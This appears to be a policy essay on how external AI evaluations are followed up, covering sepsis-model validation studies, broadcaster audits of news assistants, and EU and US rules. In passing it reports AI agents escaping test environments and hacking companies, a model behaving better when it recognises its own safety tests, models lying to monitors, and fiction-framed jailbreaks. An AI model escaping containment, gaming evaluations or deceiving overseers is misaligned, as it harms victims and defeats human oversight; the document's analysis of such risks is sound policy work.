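Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that hospitals want to catch early. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) checked the model's scores against 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, which was using it.

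The usual measure for such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a random patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't (0.5 is no better than guessing). Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports a Michigan result of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's fact sheet. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Epic criticised the findings.

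Much of the disagreement was about definitions. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis partly from billing records and treated the time a clinician intervened as the start of the illness. A model built that way can score well by recognising patients doctors already suspect have sepsis, which is little help to them.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It used an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals could train it on their own patients' data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently, so the researchers could evaluate both on the same patients.

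| Measure | Old version, range across the four systems | New version, range across the four systems |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, one score per hospital visit | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, at a setting that caught 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version did better on every measure at every site. Clinicians would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours. The test also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because these patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on scores in that period.

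The study cannot show how the new version performs without local training, because all four health systems had trained it on their own records. Some of the gain may come from that training, and a hospital that skipped it might see a smaller one. The new alerts could also have made the model look more accurate by changing which patients doctors tested for sepsis. The researchers found no change in the rate of sepsis diagnoses, so this effect was probably small.

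The choice of definition still matters. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals for more than five months without showing its scores to clinicians. Its AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three common definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition Epic had adopted, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis.

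Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began developing the new version in February 2021, four months before the 2021 study came out (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). The company has an interest in saying so, and hospitals may have complained earlier. If that date is right, the study cannot have prompted the new version, though it may have influenced the design or hurried the release.

The better model also reached customers slowly. In May 2025, more than two years after the new version's release, 125 health care organisations were running the old version and 78 the new one, according to Epic figures that Dutta and colleagues cite. By August, 95 were running the new version and more than 100 the old. A provider that fixes a flaw in a new version should set a date for retiring the old one and tell its remaining users which findings still apply to them.

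### AI assistants and the news

In February 2025 the BBC reported that 51% of the answers ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news had a significant problem. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, joined the BBC for a second round. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 2,709 answers from late May and early June 2025. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries marked the answers without knowing which assistant had written them, and found a significant problem in 45% of them.

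The 51% and 45% figures are not directly comparable, because the second covers many more countries and languages. A fairer comparison uses only the BBC's answers, where the share fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. Treating every answer as independent gives a 95% interval of 6 to 22 points for the fall. But the four assistants answered the same questions, so their results are probably correlated. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 among the four answers to each question, the interval widens to about 1 to 27 points. Chance alone is still an unlikely explanation for the fall.

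Differences between the rounds could have made the measured improvement too small or too large. In the first round, the BBC used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and in the second it used free ones. If free versions are worse, the real improvement was larger than 14 points. But the organisers chose the second round's questions further in advance, so fewer concerned fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. This would make the improvement look larger than it was.

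The improvement was also uneven. Gemini's rate of significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, but ChatGPT's and Perplexity's did not. Significant sourcing problems dropped from 27% to 10% for Copilot but stayed at about 47% for Gemini. Publicly naming Gemini did not get its sourcing problems fixed within four months. It is hard to say whether the publicity led to the other gains, since the BBC tested no unnamed assistant for comparison and the companies were updating their products anyway.

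EBU (2025) said that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The work is slow because journalists have to read every answer. The second round took 271 journalists, and according to the report, the method would need to change before anyone could use it as a regular benchmark.

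### Publicity, repetition and independence

The face analysis audits are the best evidence for the effect of publicity because they include companies that the first round did not name. The sepsis case is a reason not to assume that a critical study prompted a company to act just because its product later improved.

The case for repeating an evaluation is stronger. Without a second round, nobody outside the companies could have known that IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women was still nearly 17%, or that Gemini still had trouble with sources. The sepsis researchers had the most convincing design because they ran the old and new versions on the same patients. The face analysis and news rounds tested products at different times, so they can show that the products changed, but not whether the audits or ordinary development caused the change.

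Independent testers caught problems that did not show in the companies' own figures, largely because the testers used stricter definitions. They also confirmed sound company figures. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites for its new sepsis model, which is consistent with the outside result. Andrew Wong was lead author on both the unfavorable 2021 study and the favorable 2026 one.

None of these testers was entirely neutral. Buolamwini helped write the audit whose effects she later measured, and broadcasters compete with AI assistants for readers. But the broadcasters also reported improvements that weakened their own complaint, which counts in their favour. A provider that suspects bias can learn more by checking the transcripts than by arguing about motives.

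### How follow-up fails

Findings often stall because nobody owns them. A wrong notice period could be the responsibility of the team that runs the document search, the team that writes the system instructions or the company that trained the model, and each can plausibly blame another. Many companies seem not to have settled who is responsible even for catastrophic risks. Among the 12 companies whose policies Stelling and colleagues scored, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. A provider can make a named person the default owner of any finding that no team accepts within two days, with authority to restrict access in the meantime.

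Another common failure is to fix only the example in the headline, such as one outdated asylum support rate. To prevent this, the provider can require the owner, before closing a case, to name the wider class of error and include a test of other members of that class. For the notice-period error, the class might be every legal time limit the assistant quotes.

Some evaluators never learn what happened to their finding. In May 2026 the startup Forum AI reported that nearly 36% of answers about elections from four chatbots contained a factual error, though it had graded the answers with its own AI model. Anthropic said it would welcome the chance to review the data, and the other three companies did not comment, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Those three may have been working on the problem in private. But an evaluator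 who hears nothing does not know which version to retest, may publish a flaw that no longer exists, and has less reason to report the next one.

The provider should tell the evaluator whether it reproduced the finding, which version contains the fix, what remains open and when a retest would be useful. A short reply is enough. The provider can also reply that it reproduced the finding and decided not to fix it, if it gives a reason. It can leave out details that would help attackers.

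Providers also dismiss findings as unrealistic without checking. Anthropic later withdrew its first explanation of its models' break-ins, which shows how a plausible account can be accepted until someone tests it. When a reporter asked about the sepsis model's false alarms, Epic's spokesperson said that hospitals could tailor the model to their own practice. The answer would have been better with figures showing how many hospitals had done so and whether it had helped.

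The owner can usually check such a claim in an afternoon. Suppose an engineer argues that no real customer would put a prohibited question inside a short story. The provider already picks out about 2,000 requests of the relevant kind each day, so staff can read 200 of them and count how many use fiction. If ten do, there are probably about 100 such requests a day, and at the evaluator's success rate for fiction (16 in 100), the assistant would give prohibited help about 16 times a day. If none do, the provider can lower the finding's priority and repeat the count a week after the evaluator publishes.

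## How EU law uses external findings

A provider's legal duties in response to an external finding depend on the kind of AI the evaluator tested. The EU's AI Act has one set of monitoring rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and another for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The letting agencies' assistant probably falls under neither, because drafting replies to tenants is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses and the supplier doesn't make the underlying model.

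| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Articles 72 and 73 | Article 55, with the Code of Practice as one way to comply |
| Supervisor | Mostly national authorities | The AI Office |
| Role of external findings | One possible source for the provider's monitoring | Signatories of the Code give outside evaluators access |
| Time limit for reporting serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code |
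| Timing | Little practical effect before December 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

### High-risk systems

Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must actively collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, and use it to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The data may come from deployers or from "other sources", which include outside tests, though the article doesn't require providers to commission them. If a university study found that a recruitment tool ranked women below equally qualified men, a provider that received the study and left it out of its analysis would struggle to show that its monitoring was systematic.

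This duty still starts on 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date, because Articles 72 and 73 are outside the sections postponed by the 2026 amendments. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which cover the classification of systems, the requirements for them, and the duties of providers and deployers. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley, a law firm. Summaries of them can mislead readers about the start date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes them as moving "the obligations for high-risk AI systems" to December 2027 and August 2028.

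The difference is small in practice, because providers monitor a system against the requirements in Section 2, and no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules in Section 1 apply. The monitoring duty therefore has little effect until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The rules for the monitoring plan have changed too. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026. The amended Article 72 requires only guidance that includes a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. The European Parliament and Council of the EU describe the template as voluntary and say that providers will have more flexibility to fit monitoring to their organisation. The plan itself is still compulsory. Providers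 that want to use external findings should not wait for the template before deciding which evaluators to follow, how often to look for new results, and who will be responsible for each finding.

Article 73 gives providers 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission consulted on draft guidance in September 2025, but after the amendments came out in July 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that the final version had still not appeared.

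The Act's high-risk rules will cover a recruitment tool launched before 2 December 2027 only if its provider significantly changes the design after that date, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. This gives providers of older tools a reason to avoid thorough fixes. If an evaluator finds a deep flaw in such a tool in 2028, a thorough redesign would bring the whole tool under these rules, but a small patch probably would not. Buyers should ask why a provider keeps releasing small patches for the same finding.

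National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, and many countries were late in setting them up. The Future of Privacy Forum counted only five countries that had formally notified the Commission of their contact point, and three more were awaiting a final national decision. The AI Office supervises systems that form part of very large online platforms and, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement, systems whose maker also built the underlying model. It would therefore handle a finding about ChatGPT as a product. A finding about a small firm's recruitment tool would go to the national authority, if the country has set one up.

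### From a finding to a risk decision

Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The article does not specify who should do the testing. A recital, which explains the law but creates no duties of its own, mentions independent external testing as one option. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains firmer commitments to outside testing.

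Suppose the assistant in the 400-request example runs on its provider's own systemic-risk model, the provider has signed the Code, and all the requests sought help with cyberattacks. On Monday 1 March 2027, an evaluator with access under Measure 3.5 reports that 20 requests succeeded, 16 of them by putting the question in a piece of fiction.

Signatories monitor released models partly to learn whether a systemic risk may have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. The finding bears on both questions, so the signatory cannot treat it only as a bug. Signatories also consider information about similar models, so a second company that reads the evaluator's report should check whether requests framed as fiction get past its own model's refusals.

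The next step is the risk decision, under Measure 4.1. A signatory sorts systemic risks into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The signatory describes the safeguards required for each tier in a separate document, its Safety and Security Framework.

The evaluator's finding reduces the safety margin but does not move the model up a tier, because the model could already help with cyberattacks before anyone got past its refusals. Signatories set this margin to allow for tests that failed to draw out a model's full ability, for past errors in similar assessments, and for people getting around safeguards. If the case for releasing the model rested on its refusals, there may be no margin left.

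Under Measure 4.2, a signatory proceeds only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it:

- restricts, withdraws or recalls the model, as necessary;
- adds safeguards;
- identifies and analyses the risks again and makes a new decision.

The same applies if the signatory can foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable. In the example, tightening the filter for fictional requests and reassessing the cyber risk might be enough.

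This step is weak because the signatory makes the judgement itself, using criteria it wrote. The 12 company policies that Stelling and colleagues scored were especially poor at defining how much risk was too much. Anyone checking a signatory's work should look for a dated decision that names the finding and explains how much margin remains.

### Updating the Model Report

A signatory updates its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. Measure 7.6 gives five examples of such grounds, two of which apply particularly well to external findings.

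The first refers to the Model Report, in which the signatory lists the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. If the signatory had written that the justification fails when an outsider gets usable attack help from more than 1% of a fixed set of requests, the evaluator's 5% would clearly meet that condition. If it had written only that safeguards "become less effective", its staff could argue for months about whether the finding met the condition. Signatories should therefore write these conditions as test results that an outsider could produce.

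The other ground is a development that materially undermines the external validity of earlier evaluations, or otherwise shows that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate. For example, an evaluator might show that the model recognised the signatory's own cyber tests and behaved better in them than elsewhere. The model would not have changed since release, but the evidence for its safety would be weaker. A material improvement in testing methods also counts.

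The Code requires these updates within a "reasonable amount of time" after the signatory learns of the grounds for them, but sets no fixed deadline. Once the signatory has confirmed an update internally, it has five business days to give the AI Office access to it. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer, provided it sends an interim report without delay that includes its reasons for keeping the model available.

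The six-month update is a backstop for each signatory's most capable models. A signatory can skip it if:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report;
- a more capable model will reach the market in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk.

The first exception does not mention safeguards. A model whose refusals had stopped working could fall within it, because the model's abilities would not have changed. The general duty to update would still apply, but only if the signatory accepted that the finding had undermined its case.

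#### What the AI Office sees of the evaluator's work

Under Measure 7.4, signatories attach or link to available reports from the independent evaluators who took part in the full risk assessment, and explain why they chose those evaluators. Elsewhere in the Model Report, they describe whether and how the evaluators' input affected the decision to go ahead. Attaching a report does not imply that the signatory agrees with it. The evaluators keep control over publication, and existing confidentiality agreements still apply.

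This measure does not mention evaluators who test a model later, through the access that signatories provide for monitoring. If the evaluator's result is relevant to a systemic risk, the signatory in the example would have to describe it in its next update, but would not have to attach the evaluator's report. The AI Office might then read only the signatory's summary. Evaluators can avoid this by sending their reports to the AI Office themselves, if their agreements with the provider allow it.

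The public sees only summaries of signatories' Model Reports. Signatories publish these only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

### When a finding leads to an incident report

A successful test attack is not in itself a serious incident, since nobody has come to harm. It can still lead to an incident report if the provider searches its logs and finds that a real attacker used the same method. The time limits for the first report under Measure 9.3 depend on the harm.

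| What the model's involvement led to | Time limit for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The time limit starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, so the signatory can't wait for proof.

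If the log search on 10 March 2027 shows that a criminal used the assistant to break into a company's network, the first report is due by 15 March. It describes the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model and the signatory's response. The signatory updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Within 60 days of the resolution, it submits a final report that analyses the root cause and includes any related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses. The signatory records what it does not yet know. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

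A near miss has no deadline of its own. If the log search found that the assistant wrote working attack code for a customer who never used it, the signatory would have nothing to report within five days, but the near miss could be grounds for updating the Model Report.

The reporting deadline runs from when a provider becomes aware of an incident, so a provider that monitors its models poorly has more time after the incident to report it. One of Anthropic's incidents, a break-in in January 2026, came to light only in August. If the Code's five-day limit applied, it would have started about seven months after the break-in. Signatories promise to look for incidents, including in police and media reports, social media and research papers, so the AI Office could criticise a company for discovering an incident late even if it reported on time.

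Tests can also cause incidents, and the provider may not be present when they do. Contracts with evaluators should therefore require them to notify the provider within a day if a model gets out of a test environment, because the provider could otherwise first learn of an attack by its model from the victim.

### The Commission's own powers

An evaluator who thinks a provider has drawn the wrong conclusion cannot order the provider to do anything, but the Commission can, through the AI Office. Outsiders have a few ways to bring a finding to the Commission's attention.

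One route for external findings is through the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Under Article 90, it can issue a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. An evaluator cannot issue an alert, but a finding with a full record and transcripts would give the panel much of what it needs to do so.

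Businesses that build on someone else's model have a more direct route. A legal article on Mondaq explains that Article 89 gives them the right to complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the Act. The letting agencies' supplier could use this right if OpenAI withheld technical information that the Act entitles the supplier to have. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool that anyone can use to report the provider of an AI system that the Office supervises.

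The Commission's powers over models build on one another. Under Article 91, it can request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. In each request, it must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information it needs, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Under Article 92, the Commission can test the model itself if the answers are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the panel. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. This is the strongest use of external evaluation in the Act because the company being examined does not choose the testers or control the result.

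Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its obligations, or to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn or recalled. The provider may first offer commitments in a dialogue with the Commission, and the Commission can make them binding.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. A provider can also be fined for ignoring a request for information or obstructing an evaluation, even if its model turns out to be safe.

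The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office further powers over the systems it supervises. It can inspect premises in the EU, appoint outside experts and auditors, and order a company to keep all the data needed to check its compliance. An order to keep data matters for external findings because a provider that deletes its logs on a schedule could otherwise destroy the only evidence of whether a flaw had affected real users.

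### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it probably sent its first formal requests for information under them on 24 August. The lawyer Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and the date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, published that weekend. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) mentions the post and puts the number of recipients at more than 30.

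The Commission sent questions on safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions on copyright and training data to about 20, Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. The Commission also sent them guidance on how to run an external evaluation.

The safety questions covered what safety measures companies had in place, how they had used outside experts to test their models, and how they monitored models after release, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. A provider could answer the last two almost entirely from the kind of records described in earlier sections: each finding with its version and date, the decision that followed, the retest, and the related search of usage data. A provider that had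 to reconstruct these records after the request arrived would probably miss something, and an incomplete answer can lead to a fine.

Virkkunen told ECO that the AI Act requires outside testing of very capable models, but the wording of Article 55 is weaker. Companies that signed the Code of Practice have promised outside testing, subject to the Code's exceptions. A company that has not signed could argue that good internal tests satisfy the article. The Commission may be right that the most capable models need outside testers to meet the state of the art, but no court has ruled on the point.

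Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". The amended Act uses similar wording for requests about AI systems, as opposed to models. Companies may decline those requests, but any answer they give must be correct. Mondaq treats the August requests as binding, which fits the rules on models. The companies replied in any case, and in November the AI Office was still analysing their answers.

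On Friday 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

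That seems to conflict with Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), in which Commission officials said that both companies had told them of incidents before these became public. Both accounts can be true, because the officials were speaking on 31 July about the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's first three incidents, and more incidents came to light later. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that by October Virkkunen was also citing incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluation organisations. She told ECO that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If so, even prompt reporting would leave gaps, and the Commission would also need evidence from outside testers and victims.

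Punto Informatico called the October events an investigation, but its report described requests for information. Virkkunen said in November that investigations could follow later. In early December 2026, requests for information were still the only formal measures on public record.

#### Models that are still in testing

Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models on the market, in which case an escape during a test would fall outside it. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission will not apply the rules to the testing phase, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

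The official's position makes sense as policy, since a hacked company suffers the same damage whether or not the model is on sale, but its legal basis is weaker, and a company facing a large fine would have good reason to challenge it. Signatories have less room to object because they promised to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release. An evaluator who finds a problem in an unreleased model should record whether it affected anything outside the test environment, because the Commission's authority may depend on that.

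### Burden on companies

The European Parliament and Council of the EU accepted much of the complaint about the burden of the high-risk rules, concluding that delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. It is hard to blame a small firm for failing to meet requirements that nobody has yet turned into workable tests. But because the high-risk rules have been delayed, they will not yet help applicants if an evaluator shows in 2027 that a recruitment tool treats them unfairly, although laws against discrimination will still apply.

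The same complaint is weaker for the most capable models. The safety requests went to only about ten companies, several of which already pay for outside tests, and the amendments did not change Article 55. Smaller signatories can give less detail in their Model Reports. The Code doesn't require signatories to report every finding separately to the AI Office, which would be a heavy burden. Most of the work for a signatory is keeping good records, which it needs for its own monitoring anyway.

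### Staff and access at the AI Office

The think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate for its enforcement work, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. Before its enforcement powers took effect, the whole Office had just over 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Office was adding 38 people.

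The AI Office has forty people for about ten companies, or four per company if they did nothing else. METR alone has six employees with staff-level access at Anthropic. The Office has to read Model Reports, analyse answers, follow up incidents and now supervise some AI systems. The amended Act requires "adequate resources" for the Office but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure. With so few people, the Office will probably have to rely on external evaluators for much of its technical evidence, which makes their independence more important.

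Access was the other weakness. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cyber version of GPT-5.5, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not produced access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Among public authorities, only the UK's AI Security Institute had been able to test that model directly. Since August, the Commission has been able to demand access. It also needs somewhere safe to run the tests, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building its own secure test environments. Until these are ready, its power to evaluate models is of limited use.

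### Dialogue or early enforcement

The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical dialogue with providers and to use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough. Dialogue can help because a company may share a finding it only partly understands with a regulator it trusts, but withhold it from one likely to fine it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic briefed officials before going public in July.

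The argument for moving faster rests on the same incidents. The Commission had held dialogues with providers for a year and still learned of some of them from the press. Formal requests seem a reasonable middle course, since they take few resources, set a deadline and carry a penalty for misleading answers. Fines are harder to justify at this stage. The AI Office has not yet said publicly what a good answer on external evaluation looks like, beyond the Code and the guidance it sent with the requests.

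The Code's voluntary status limits what the Commission can enforce. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, but it states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Parliament and Council of the EU describe such codes as having limited legal effect, with no presumption of conformity. If a signatory sends an incident report on day eight when the Code's deadline is day five, the Commission would probably have to show that the delay breached Article 55, which requires reporting "without undue delay". The Code's deadline would be strong but not conclusive evidence of what that phrase means.

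Evaluators are in an even weaker position because they are not parties to the Code. If a signatory closed an evaluator's account in retaliation, the evaluator probably could not sue it for breaking its commitment under the Code. A contract that repeats the Code's terms on access, publication and retaliation would let the evaluator enforce them.

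## How other governments use external findings

In December 2026, neither US federal law nor UK law required the maker of a general-purpose AI model to let outsiders test it. California requires companies to disclose some information about outside testing, the UK relies on companies to give access voluntarily, and members of the US Congress have proposed much stronger rules. Under a far older US regime for medical devices, makers already use outside studies in their monitoring.

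| Regime | Who must test | Testing after release | Who sees the results | What a bad result triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | The developer | At the developer's discretion | The public sees summaries | Usually nothing unless someone comes to harm |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | At the developer's discretion | The public sees summaries | Much the same as in California |
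| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Yes | Verifiers and the regulator, with a public summary | An emergency order, if catastrophe is imminent |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Independent verifiers | Main check is before release | The regulator | Refusal of approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Evaluators stay in the company | The government | A block on release |
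| US medical devices (in force) | The manufacturer | Yes | The regulator, with a public database of incident reports | A report, correction or recall |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nobody | Sometimes | The company and ministers, with some publication | Nothing in law |
| Paris Call | Nobody | In principle | The public, for non-sensitive findings | Nothing in law |

### California, New York and Illinois

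California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them.

The Act sets no minimum for outside testing, so a company could truthfully describe very little of it. But if a company promises in its framework that an independent evaluator will test every major model, and then releases one that no outsider has tested, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Companies therefore have a reason to describe their outside testing vaguely.

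Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, large developers also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They do not have to publish the evaluators' own reports. Anyone tracking the results of a repeated test gets at most one new summary per release, and it may not mention that test.

External findings rarely count as incidents under SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that most of the Act's categories of "critical safety incident" require actual harm such as death or injury. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but it excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. If an evaluator gets a model to lie to its monitors, the company probably has nothing to report,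 although the same lie in ordinary use could qualify. The break-ins by Claude models probably fell outside the definition too, because they injured nobody and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

When an incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office, so an evaluator who finds evidence of real harm doesn't have to rely on the company to pass it on.

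New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but does not take effect until January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new state laws. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once they determine it has happened. The maximum penalty will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that operates in both states should plan around New York's shorter deadline.

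Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, Tam reports. These audits check compliance and do not test the model itself. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test required by its framework even if an outside evaluator had bypassed the model's safeguards in ten minutes. Providers should record audit results and evaluation findings separately, because a clean audit does not show that a problem found by an evaluator has been fixed.

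### Proposals in the US Congress

Three proposals to regulate the most capable models were before Congress in early December 2026, and none is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation regime for advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

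#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has two versions. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as still in committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan published a summary, but not the full text, of a revised version on 19 November. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, so details of the July bill may not survive.

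According to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the July bill divides developers by size. All developers of frontier models would publish a report on each new or substantially modified model and tell the regulator about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from use inside the company. Very large developers would undergo assessments by independent verification organisations, private bodies that the regulator would license and oversee. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, describes these assessments as ongoing, so they would continue after release.

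The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day. A company that failed to report an incident for 30 days could owe up to $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

After a bad assessment, the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The text of the July bill, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An assistant could become slightly more willing to help with fraud each month without ever reaching this threshold.

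Hashim and colleagues call the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. A verifier can therefore judge whether a company manages risk well by the company's own framework, but has no federal limit to compare results with.

The July bill would have replaced the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The revised version would let states keep laws that protect people better than the federal law does.

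#### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before it releases an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would test the model, and the regulator would decide whether to approve it. The bill would make external findings a condition of release, which none of the state laws does.

Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The administration's formal requests have been softer. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order asking for early access to models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external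 safety auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

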